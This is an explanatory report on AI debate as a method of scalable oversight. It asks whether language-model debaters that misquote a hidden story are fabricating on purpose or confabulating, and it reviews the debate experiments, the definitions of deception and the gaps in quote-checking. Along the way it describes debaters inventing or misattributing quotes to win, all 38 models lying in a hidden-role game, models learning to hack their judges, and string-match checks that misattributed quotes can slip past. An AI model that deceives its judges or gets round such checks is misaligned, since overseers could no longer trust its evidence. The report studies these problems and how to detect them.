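# Strategic fabrication versus confabulation in language-model debaters

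## How language-model debates work

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who knows less than they do, picks one. Researchers study it as a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. The debaters in recent experiments are language models, like those behind ChatGPT, and they often argue about a text that the judge cannot read. Sometimes they quote words that are not in the text or misreport its contents. Language models also make such mistakes when nobody gains from them, so these may be ordinary errors. But a false quote could win a debate, so the model may have produced it for that reason. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what the debaters see, what instructions they get and what the judge can check.

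### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their trainers. People can train a model by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones, so Irving and colleagues suggested letting a second model find the faults. Two agents each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's.

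In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weak point in the other's last statement instead of listing every argument for and against either place. The debate ends when one of them has no reply left that would change the judge's mind.

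The hope for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a liar's opponent can find the flaw and show it to the judge. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate also has a mathematical version. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H limited to computations of polynomial length (roughly, quick ones). Answering a question q alone, H can handle the class of problems called P. If a model supplies evidence x for H to check, H can also handle NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check given a proof. If an opponent can reply, the question becomes whether some x survives every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another quantifier. With polynomially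 many rounds, optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting primes shows how debate can narrow a dispute. Alice claims that a certain number of primes lie below a very large number x, and that a certain number lie below half of x. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the two halves must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After enough splits, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check without help. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, because real models don't play optimally and human judges aren't algorithms.

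A debate needs to end in a fact that the judge can see directly. "AI Safety via Debate" states that "debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie." For example, arguing over whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. The paper's one machine-learning experiment met this condition. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier. They could pick misleading pixels but could not fake one. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when given six pixels that the debaters had chosen.

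In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither earns a reward for defending a falsehood. Irving and colleagues counted this among their reasons for optimism. In their tests, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. The later experiments with language models also assign the sides in advance, so one debater in every pair must argue for something untrue.

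### A debate about a story the judge cannot read

Debate experiments need debaters who have an advantage over the judge, and in 2023 it was hard to find a model that reliably reasoned better than a careful person. Irving and colleagues had already suggested giving the debaters more knowledge than the judge instead. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by having people debate questions about a story while withholding the story from the judge.

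The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about English passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers had read the whole passage, and skimming is often not enough to answer the questions, since people working under tight time limits could answer only half of them. The debate experiments use the dataset's science-fiction stories, so the judge cannot rely on general knowledge. Michael and colleagues found that in 91% of their debates the judge's initial estimate was between 45% and 55%, meaning the judge had no idea which answer was right.

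Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the same kind of debate with language models on both sides. They kept questions that every unhurried reader but fewer than half of the hurried readers had answered correctly. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that human readers had picked as the best distractor. Both debaters received the full story. In each of three rounds, they simultaneously wrote arguments of about 100 words, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds. The judge read the transcript and saw only the lines of the story that the debaters quoted.

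A program usually compares each quote with the text of the story and marks it verified if the words match and unverified if they do not. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotes.

One of the debates that Khan and colleagues print is about what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers say that she is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes on a hike with him. The correct answer adds that they prospect, find no radioactivity and have lunch, while the wrong one adds that Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the way. The debater with the wrong answer opens strongly, with a long quote in which Eddie explains what happens to uranium atoms inside a reactor. Its opponent replies that this lecture comes later, at dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. The first debater produces more of Eddie's physics,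 but by the third round it has retreated to arguing that Teena's education runs through the whole story, so the timing hardly matters. The human judge notices that the isotope talk seems to belong to the dinner and puts 85% on the correct answer.

Debate worked here as its inventors hoped. A passage about isotopes looked like good evidence for the wrong answer until another reader of the story said where it came from.

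In another transcript, the judge chooses the wrong answer, with 55% confidence. The question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator are disguised aliens who have a short conversation. Paul is researching for a meat trust (his people eat humanoids), and the narrator is scouting for thrill tourists. The debater defending the wrong answer quotes the narrator's speech and attributes it to Paul. When its opponent objects, it repeats the claim, and in the last round it falsely adds that Paul says these words in reply to the narrator's question. The opponent is right about who said what but keeps quoting the same line, which doesn't identify the speaker. The sentence after the speech begins "Paul frowned", and quoting that far would probably have shown that the narrator was speaking.

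Every word of the tourist speech is in the story, but the debater attributed it to the wrong speaker. A program that only matches strings of words cannot detect this error. The transcript alone does not show whether the model confused two speakers in a dialogue without speaker tags or attributed the speech to Paul because its side of the debate needed him to have said it.

### Honest and dishonest roles

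A debater is in the honest role if assigned the correct answer and in the dishonest role if assigned the incorrect one. The names are a little misleading because they describe only the assignment, not whether any given sentence from the debater is true.

A debater in the honest role can still invent a quote. Like its opponent, it is trying to persuade the judge, and a made-up line stating the correct answer would help it as much as a fake would help the other side. It may also misremember a real line. Khan and colleagues reviewed every case in which their human judges chose wrongly and recorded what contributed to the mistake. The honest side's use of unverified quotes contributed to 3% of the mistaken judgments in which the judge had heard only one expert, and to none of the mistaken judgments in debates. These figures don't show how often honest-role debaters misquote, because they count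 only quotes that contributed to a judge's mistake. An unverified quote may also be a real line with slightly wrong wording rather than an invention.

A debater can play the dishonest role without being dishonest in the ordinary sense. Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same instructions apart from the answer to defend, and never told a debater that its answer was wrong. A model in the dishonest role therefore had to work this out from the story, and might not do so. The researchers had tried separate prompts, with tips on deception for the dishonest side, but the models then tended to admit that they were defending the incorrect answer. In debates where the judge could ask questions between rounds, the prompt included a reminder that winning was the primary objective, "not absolute honesty". The prompt for ordinary debates had no such line.

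### Consultancy, and the first results

Experimenters test whether having an opponent matters by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. The judge can ask questions, but no opponent points out what the consultant leaves out. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison and meant consultancy to represent a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which a person rates the answers of one model that may not be telling the truth.

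Consultants in the dishonest role can mislead a judge with real quotes. In one consultancy from Khan and colleagues, the question is why nobody in a small town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. Gorka is a visitor from another star, but the consultant argues that he is using a fake name while he stays in town. It quotes several townspeople who don't know him and never mentions the passage in which the visitors talk of having travelled between star systems for centuries. The judge asks whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, gets a confident answer, and ends up leaning towards the wrong conclusion. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge similarly failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

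The first results with language models were flat. Michael and colleagues had human debaters from a university debate team, and with them judges reached 84% accuracy in debate against 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 took over the arguing, the difference disappeared. Khan and colleagues, working between November 2023 and January 2024 with the newer GPT-4-Turbo, had each debater draft sixteen versions of every argument and let a scoring model keep the most persuasive. This time debate helped. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and 88% of the time after a debate. For model judges the figures were 48% and 76%. Consultancy came out in between, at 78% for humans and 54% for models. (Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* sets the 76% against a "debate-free" 54%, which is the consultancy figure and not the score of a judge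 left alone.)

These numbers come from outdated models in an unusual setting. When Khan and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did worse than simply asking the model on nearly every benchmark, and a weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from GPT-4's arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a 2024 criticism that hiding a text from the judge creates only an information gap, while future systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning and creativity. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from debate, as does *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies models trained on feedback from other models. However, the second paper predicts that training with debate will teach models to hack the judge, meaning to win approval without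 being right, unless somebody restricts what the debaters can do.

Verified quotes are one such restriction, and the 2024 results depend heavily on them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Without a way to show the judge real evidence, a debater in the dishonest role could make up another story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who has never seen the original couldn't tell. Quotes serve the same purpose as the pixels in the 2018 work, except that a language model can write a quote that isn't in the story, while the 2018 agents couldn't invent pixels.

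## What would make an invented quote strategic

Suppose the debater with the wrong answer in the debate about Teena and Eddie had quoted the story as saying, "All the way up the trail, Eddie taught Teena about isotopes," when the story contains no such sentence. The quote would help that debater if the judge believed it, but that alone wouldn't explain why the model wrote it.

An invented quote could be confabulation, meaning false content produced as ordinary model error. Psychologists use the word for patients who fill gaps in their memory with things that never happened and believe them. A model that made an error while reproducing the story would be doing something similar. Or the model may have written a line that suited its argument while nothing in the process tracked whether the story contained it. Philosophers call this indifference to truth "bullshit". The third possibility is strategic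 fabrication in the strict sense, where the model represents the line as false and produces it because it helps win.

The judge would see the same words whether the quote was strategic or confabulated. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of misleading output from language models, treats the distinction as a question of which explanation has the best support, not as a property of the output. Finding that explanation means looking at what else the model does, especially when false quotes no longer help it win.

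### How false quotes arise without an aim

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then adjust it in post-training to give useful answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages produce confident falsehoods, and that pretraining would do so even if the training text contained no errors.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing statements with marking them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely generated errors would do well, so a model that does badly at marking must also generate errors. The bound is

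err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the marking test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore output false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) made an earlier version of this argument.

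Such errors can occur even when nobody benefits from them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A debater doesn't need to remember anything from training, because the whole story is in its prompt. But models also make mistakes about text in their prompts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. It probably miscounted because it receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right.

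A language model can misquote a 5,000-token story for reasons as mundane as those that make it miscount letters. It has no copy-and-paste function, so it writes a quote one token at a time, and each choice depends on both the story and the patterns the model has learned for similar sentences. As a result, it can replace an unusual phrase with a common one or merge two similar passages.

The request can also cause false quotes. A debater in the dishonest role has to defend an answer that the story doesn't support, so the quote it needs may not exist. If the model starts a quote anyway, the most fluent continuation is a sentence that sounds like the story and fits the argument. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and it should happen more often in the dishonest role, so finding more false quotes there is only weak evidence of strategy.

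Post-training should reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are teaching them to bluff when they don't know the answer.

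Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A guess made with confidence p has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

A debate in which nobody checks quotes is like an exam that deducts nothing for wrong answers. Writing "I can't find a line that supports this" gives up a chance to persuade the judge, while inventing a line carries no penalty. The word "incentive" is ambiguous here. A model might invent quotes because its earlier training rewarded guessing, or because an invented quote would win this particular debate. Only the second case counts here as strategic fabrication. In the first case, the model should also invent quotes when it has nothing to win, such as when someone asks it for a neutral summary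 with quotations.

### What counts as deception

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) summarises Ward and colleagues' belief-based account of deception as intentionally communicating something that the speaker doesn't believe to be true. It matters whether the definition requires the absence of belief or actual disbelief. Suppose a model internally estimates a 30% chance that a line is in the story. It doesn't believe the line is there, but it hasn't ruled it out. Quoting the line with full confidence is deceptive if deception requires only the absence of belief, but a bluff if it requires disbelief. This report counts a quote as knowing fabrication only if there is independent evidence that the model represented it as false, so a bluff doesn't qualify.

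Belief-based definitions match how people usually use the word "lie", but they are hard to apply to language models because researchers disagree about what would show that a model believes something. A model's written reasoning, which some researchers treat as a record of its beliefs, may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Functional definitions avoid the problem by looking at effects. Biologists say that a harmless insect with a wasp's colours deceives birds, and nobody supposes that the insect has a plan. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, build their definition on this tradition. A signaler sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

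- the action actually or potentially benefits the signaler;
- the action is rational given what the receiver believes;
- the receiver's belief differs from the signaler's own.

If the judge believes the line about the trail and picks the wrong answer, the first two conditions hold. The third, that the judge's belief differs from the debater's, can't be checked without knowing what the debater believes, yet Chen and colleagues want a definition that doesn't depend on the model's mental states. Elsewhere in the survey they ask instead whether the signal causes a false belief, which an experimenter can check.

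They also describe three grades of error. A model that cites a non-existent paper because it has no real reference has simply made a mistake. If the fake reference happens to impress the user, the mistake benefits the model by accident. It becomes deception when the model consistently uses false information to gain trust or influence decisions. They identify deception by three signs: the falsehood becomes more likely as it becomes more useful, it recurs in similar contexts, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.

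In a debate, usefulness to the debater is the strongest evidence that an invented quote is strategic. Recurrence is weaker evidence, because a model that garbles a passage once may garble it every time. The effect on the judge can even be misleading. If a judge ignores every unverified quote, a deliberate invention has no effect, while an innocent misreading that passes the check may decide the debate. Chen and colleagues separate hallucination from deception partly by the absence of any benefit to the model, but this doesn't help in a debate, where almost any false quote could benefit its author.

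Shi and colleagues use "deception" even more broadly, for any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. They place cases on a scale from behavioral, where misleading output is a side effect of training, to strategic, where the model selects it to advance an objective. To illustrate the range, they describe a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked good information, learned to agree with users, or been trying to keep the user engaged.

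Shi and colleagues' table of examples puts "invented quotes" at the behavioral end, next to fabricated citations, and sources fabricated for credibility at the strategic end. Classifying a case as strategic requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. These conditions are close to the strict sense of strategic fabrication. So when Shi and colleagues call an invented quote deceptive, they aren't yet explaining why the model invented it. Little existing work would provide that evidence. Only three of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed test how models attribute information to sources, and they found no systematic benchmark for the strategic manipulation of citations.

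### Indifference to truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth to say something else, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true and may say something true by luck. Chen and colleagues take this distinction from Hicks and colleagues (2024), who applied it to language models and described the models' output as showing a "reckless disregard for the truth".

Chen and colleagues call it bullshit when a model indifferent to truth sometimes says something false that happens to help it. They call it deception when the false statements reliably help the model and the pattern persists because training has rewarded it, even if the model never represented anything as false. Shi and colleagues have no separate category for indifference. Most of it would fall at the behavioral end of their scale, alongside hallucination and agreement with users.

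Indifference and copying failure need different fixes, though neither is lying in the belief-based sense. If a debater can reproduce long passages accurately but has learned that a plausible quote is good enough, penalising false quotes in training should make it more accurate. A debater that can't reproduce long passages accurately will keep making mistakes even when accuracy matters.

### Two questions and four cases

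The definitions disagree because they address two different questions: whether false quoting increases when it is rewarded, and whether the model represents the quote as false. For a given debater, the answer to either question can be yes while the other is no. The examples in the table all use the line about the trail, and the details in each cell are invented for illustration.

| | The model doesn't represent the quote as false | The model represents the quote as false |
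|---|---|---|
| False quoting doesn't rise when it pays | Confabulation. The debater merges the hike with the lecture at dinner. It makes the same mistake when someone asks for a plain summary. | Knowing fabrication without strategy. The debater has registered that no such line exists, but the format calls for a quote, so it fills the space. It does this even on points that nobody disputes. |
| False quoting rises when it pays | Incentive-sensitive fabrication without knowledge. Training has favoured vivid quotes that name the answer, and the debater produces one without any representation of whether the story contains it. | Strategic fabrication in the strict sense. The debater has registered that the lecture happens at dinner, and moves it to the trail because the judge can't check. |

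In the easily overlooked case at the bottom left, somebody repeatedly keeps the most persuasive of many arguments. If false quotes are persuasive, the surviving arguments will contain more of them even if the model had no aim. This pattern is deception under a functional definition but not under a belief-based one. The distinction matters a lot for deciding whether the model is a liar, but the harm to someone who wants to trust the outcome of a debate is the same either way.

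The top right shows why evidence of knowledge isn't enough either. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may encode the correct answer internally and still give a false one for non-strategic reasons. They expect a strategic model to also represent what the recipient believes and what the model would gain by changing that belief.

A single false quote can't show whether a debater invents quotes more often when they are more useful. Experimenters have to compare the share of quotes that are false across many debates, some in which false quotes are more useful than in others. The number of false quotes isn't enough, because a prompt that tells the debater to be as persuasive as possible may lead it to quote more, which would produce more false quotes even if its accuracy hadn't changed.

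### Whether arguing an assigned side is lying

Someone might object that the question is confused, because the experimenters told the debater to defend a false answer. A barrister who says her client is innocent isn't lying in the usual sense, and neither is a student who draws the wrong side in a school debate, because the audience knows they are arguing a case. A judge in a debate experiment likewise knows that one of the two debaters is defending a wrong answer. If nobody takes "Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the way" as the debater's sincere opinion, it is hard to call it a lie.

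The objection fails under a functional definition of deception, but that definition is too broad to be useful here. A debater in the dishonest role that wins has led the judge to a false belief and benefited from it, even if it quoted the story accurately. Every such win would count as deception as long as the third condition holds, so the label would not distinguish debates with invented evidence from the rest.

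Games with hidden roles raise the same difficulty. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave 38 models the written history of a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret teams. Each model played the hidden leader. The other players demanded to know its team, and admitting the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once. Their role was stated in the prompt, so misreading a long text is an unlikely explanation. But people normally bluff in this game. Each model also had between two and thirty trials. The variants DeLeeuw and colleagues describe renamed the teams or shortened the history, while lying remained the way to win. These variants show that models will say false things for an assigned role, but not how much this depends on the payoff.

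Inventing a quote goes beyond arguing an assigned side. The role covers which answer to defend, which evidence to stress and what to leave out, and a judge who knows the rules can allow for all of that. But a debater who offers a quote is making a claim about what is on a page the judge can't see, and the judge has no reason to discount that claim just because the debater has a side. Courts make the same distinction. Lawyers may argue for clients they privately think are guilty, but as Shi and colleagues note, courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a language model had made up, beginning with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.

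An invented quote is also harder to answer than a real one taken out of context. An opponent can answer the real quote by quoting the text around it, but without a quote checker, it can only deny that an invented line appears in the source.

Whether a debater's role extends to inventing evidence depends on its instructions. In Khan and colleagues' interactive debates, a model could read the reminder that winning came before honesty as permission to invent evidence. Its false quotes would still be strategic if it produced them to win, but they would be weaker evidence of what the model does when nobody has relaxed the rules. An experiment gives clearer evidence if the prompt allows one-sided argument but explicitly forbids made-up quotes.

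### Inventions that look good

Chatbot users argue about invented quotes too, with no debate or judge involved. In one online exchange, a user had asked ChatGPT to pull quotes from a large PDF and got quotes that weren't in it. When he insisted on real ones, it invented more. He described this as close to lying. He said he wouldn't have minded random mistakes much, but these quotes were exactly what he had hoped to find, and looked like answers that would earn a high reward in training if they were real. He also thought the model very likely "knew" it couldn't read the file properly, and it hadn't told him.

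Another participant saw the invented quotes as a reliability fault. He tried the same file and prompt. The free version of ChatGPT immediately answered that it couldn't read the document. A paid version gave one short quote that really was in the text, apparently from memory, because when he asked for longer ones it replied that it couldn't read the PDF. Others on this side of the argument compared invented quotes to stumbling over words, because the model can recognise the mistake when someone asks about it but not while writing.

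An invented quote that fits the request is weaker evidence of strategy than it seems. A request for quotes supporting a claim describes what a satisfying answer looks like, and a model that only continues text fluently will produce something that matches. In a debate, the model is prompted to support one answer, so a quote it invents will nearly always favour that answer, whether or not the model has a strategy.

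The complaint about the unreadable file is stronger. If the model had information that it couldn't read the document, it left out something the user plainly needed, and ordinary fluency doesn't explain that omission as easily. But confirming this requires evidence about the model's state when it wrote the quotes. A later admission doesn't provide that evidence, because the user's challenge gives the model new information, and models often agree with people who tell them they are wrong.

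### What each explanation predicts

Strategic fabrication and confabulation predict different changes in false quoting when experimenters change the debate, but their predictions partly overlap. Both predict more false quotes in the dishonest role, confabulation because real support is scarcer there. A warning that a program will check every quote could also reduce careless errors, so a modest drop after a warning doesn't prove that the earlier quotes were strategic. The evidence for strategy would be stronger if false quotes disappeared only when the debater expected a check and returned when it didn't, or if the debater switched to real quotes attributed to the wrong speaker, which would still pass the check.

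Private reasoning can provide more direct evidence. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge could see. If a debater wrote there that the story lacks a line, then put that line in quotation marks in its argument, the quote would be hard to explain as a copying error. The absence of such a note proves much less, since a model needn't write down everything that affects its output.

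In the table, "reward-shaped indifference" means that training has favoured useful quotes but the model does not represent whether a given quote is real.

| What changes | Confabulation | Reward-shaped indifference | Strategic fabrication in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | False quotes in both roles, with more in the dishonest role where real support is scarce | More in the dishonest role, and wherever a vivid quote would help | More in the dishonest role, mainly on points that real quotes can't win |
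| Checking | Little change after a warning, apart from some extra care | Little change after a warning, but a fall after training with checks | A quick fall when the debater expects a check, perhaps with more misstated sources |
| Capability | A fall as models get better at copying from long texts | No clear direction, since better models can both copy and invent more convincingly | Fewer careless errors, while useful inventions may persist and become harder to spot |
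| Training to win | No consistent rise, unless training makes copying worse or supporting quotes scarcer | A rise if judges reward false quotes, and a fall if they punish them | A rise if false quotes win, with the model still able to hold back when they don't |
| Private reasoning | Notes that treat the quote as real | Notes about what would persuade, with nothing about whether the line exists | Notes that the line is missing or altered, or a plan to invent it, if the model writes this down |

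## How to find and classify false quotes in a transcript

Testing these predictions means counting false quotes under different conditions. Quote-checking programs reject some quotes with harmless errors and accept some that are seriously misleading, so somebody also has to read the transcripts.

### The string-match check

Khan and colleagues told their debaters to put every quote from the story between tags that a program can find. They said that an external fact checker would look for a direct match and that later rounds would show the result. They also told debaters to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotes. Any false quotes in these debates therefore came from models that had been told about the check.

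The program removes punctuation from both the quote and the story and converts them to lower case. It marks the quote verified only if the story contains it as one unbroken string. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

Ignoring punctuation keeps a missing comma from failing an accurate quote, but punctuation sometimes changes the meaning. If a character asks, "The captain took it?", a debater can quote this as "The captain took it." and the program will verify it. The program will reject a quote that leaves out the middle of a sentence, even if the debater honestly marks the gap with an ellipsis, because the remaining words don't form an unbroken string in the story. It will verify a quote that silently drops words from either end of the sentence.

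The program only processes tagged quotes, so if a debater uses ordinary quotation marks instead, it leaves the quote unmarked. Khan and colleagues counted these quotes separately. Anyone looking for false quotes has to find the untagged ones another way, for example by searching for quotation marks and phrases like "the story states".

A faulty quote can come from the debate software or a second model rather than the debater. Khan and colleagues rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words, but when too few drafts remained, their software shortened the long ones to fit. If the cut fell inside a quote, the software added a closing tag and sent what was left to be checked, so half a sentence could be marked as verified although the debater had quoted all of it. These arguments end with a note that they were truncated, so a reader can set them aside. In some runs, a second model criticised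 each draft and suggested better quotes. Khan and colleagues say they still needed to get better at stopping this critic from misquoting the story, so a debater could have copied a false quote from it.

### Why "unverified" doesn't mean "invented"

Khan and colleagues modelled their check on one that Ansh Radhakrishnan described in a 2023 progress update on debate research at Anthropic. Radhakrishnan's check marks a quote that fails the match as unverified, even if the model "made a benign error rather than outright fabrication."

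One debate Anthropic printed is about where a man called Dan takes a character called Blote in a flying machine. The correct answer is a prison, and the wrong one is a time machine factory. The debater arguing for the factory gives three quotes, all verified. The debater arguing for the prison relies mainly on a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and the machine passes through a barred door. The program marked that passage unverified.

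The passage is several sentences long and includes details that are irrelevant to the argument, such as a lever and two blurred figures. So it is probably mostly genuine, with a small error or some missing text, though we would have to compare it with the story to be sure. Someone who judged honesty by the marks alone would conclude that the debater with the correct answer was the one making things up.

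### A stricter test for fake quotes

Khan and colleagues used n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, to count quotes that were more likely to be invented. ("With the map" is a 3-gram.) Their program again normalises the quote and the story, then measures how much their n-grams overlap. It counts a quote as fake if the quote is more than seven words long and shares no n-grams with the story. The researchers used this test to compare debaters built on different models.

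A model trying to copy a real sentence would almost always get a few consecutive words right, so a long quote with no overlap is unlikely to be a copying error. But the test misses every invented quote of seven words or fewer, even though a short one, such as a five-word confession, could decide a debate.

The test can also miss longer inventions that borrow the story's vocabulary. How many it misses depends on n, which Khan and colleagues don't specify. If n is two, it misses any line containing "the captain" when the story also uses that phrase. If n is five, it misses far fewer inventions. Convincing inventions usually mention the story's characters and places, so with a small n the test would miss many of the most dangerous ones.

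The test can also lead to the opposite mistake, because a quote can differ from the story's wording without inventing an event. For example, a debater might put quotation marks around an accurate paraphrase or a sentence from its opponent's argument.

The count of fake quotes is a rough minimum for the number of invented lines, and the count of unverified quotes is closer to a maximum, at least among tagged quotes. If the two counts are far apart, the experimenters don't yet know how much their debaters invented.

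### Five kinds of misquotation

To narrow that range, somebody has to compare the failed quotes with the source. A program can help by finding the passage each quote most resembles. Khan and colleagues used a similar search to shorten stories to fit a model's input limit. They moved a window along the text and kept any stretch that overlapped enough with a quote from a human debater.

A reader can then sort the faults into five classes. To illustrate them, suppose the debaters disagree about whether a ship's captain stole a map, and that the story contains this made-up sentence:

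"I saw the captain with the map, but it was too dark to be sure," Orla told the cook.

The debater in each row of the table argues that the captain is the thief.

| Class | What the debater writes | String match |
|---|---|---|
| Small copying slip | Orla says, "I saw the captain with a map, but it was too dark to be sure." | Fails, though the meaning is nearly the same |
| Spliced or trimmed quote | Spliced: Orla says, "I saw the captain with the map, to be sure." Trimmed: Orla says, "I saw the captain with the map." | The spliced version fails and the trimmed version passes, though both remove her doubt |
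| Wrong speaker or place | The cook says, "I saw the captain with the map, but it was too dark to be sure." | Passes, though the cook saw nothing |
| Wholly invented line | The story says, "The captain slipped the map into his coat and hurried below." | Fails |
| Real quote that doesn't support the claim | Orla's full sentence, correctly attributed, followed by "This proves that the captain stole the map." | Passes |

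Slips, splices and inventions are false quotes because they contain words or sequences of words that aren't in the source. The other faults, including quotes trimmed until their meaning changes, count as misstated sources.

Every quote in the last class passes a string match because the words are accurate, but the debater misstates what they show. In Blote's debate, for example, Blote arrives and announces that "this must be the assembly area", then remarks on the machines' "bar-type construction". The debater arguing for the factory presents this as confirmation that the characters have reached it. But they are in a prison, so Blote is presumably describing the bars of the cells. The quote is verified and attributed to the right speaker, but the debater has used a character's mistake as evidence.

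The program also misses quotes attributed to the wrong speaker, like the tourist speech in the Tangier debate, and quotes placed at the wrong point in the story. In another of Anthropic's transcripts, about a ship's passenger, Mrs. Perkins, and a young man called Johnny, the correct answer is that he finds her amusing. The debater defending that answer quotes a line in which Johnny laughs and asks why she is going to Earth. It presents the line first as his reaction when she says she carries no family photographs, and later as his reaction when she admits she tricked some pirates. Unless the story repeats the line word for word, one of these placements is wrong, yet the program verified the quote both times. The debater was in the honest role and had another verified quote about Johnny suppressing a smile, so a mix-up seems more likely than a strategy, but the transcript doesn't rule out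 either.

Borderline cases need written rules. A slip should count as small only if it makes no difference to the disputed point. Quoting "the map" as "a map" is a small slip in most debates, but not if the story has two maps and the debaters disagree about which one the captain took. Splicing is harder to distinguish from invention. One reasonable rule is to call a quote spliced if the reader can point to the passages that most of its words came from, and invented otherwise. The reader should also note whether the source supports the content of an invented quote, to distinguish a paraphrase in quotation marks from an event that never happened.

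One quote can have several faults. A debater might trim Orla's sentence and also attribute it to the cook, and recording only one fault would hide the other. Repetition can also distort the totals, because a debater that uses the same false quote in all three rounds has made only one error, or perhaps one deliberate choice. Counting each distinct quote once and reporting repeats separately avoids this distortion.

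The classes would reveal whether a model had switched from inventing lines to misusing real ones. If we only counted unverified quotes, that switch would look like an improvement. The classes don't show why a model produced a faulty quote.

### When the evidence comes from web pages

A story is a single fixed text, so a program can search all of it. Debates about real-world claims draw on many sources, which the debaters often paraphrase. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o argued over 121 factual claims about Covid-19. The human judges, some with mainstream views about the disease and others sceptical, couldn't read the sources and had to rely on the debaters.

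For each claim, Rahman and colleagues collected the top 15 web search results. They deliberately gave the debaters both accurate sources and misinformation, because people encounter both online. Search results include only short snippets of text, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand the snippets to give the debaters enough material to cite. They say they took care to keep the expansions faithful to the originals.

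Rahman and colleagues' debaters marked their evidence with a "v_evidence" tag, which resembles Khan and colleagues' tag for verified quotes but has a different meaning. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater tagged a passage as a quote, and a separate program decided whether to mark it verified. Rahman and colleagues' debaters wrote the "v_evidence" tag themselves and added a link to the source. One version of the prompt told them to make their points in their own words and to tag only a "key insight" of five to ten words. The matching instructions for model judges said that evidence counts as verified if both the tagged words and a link are present.

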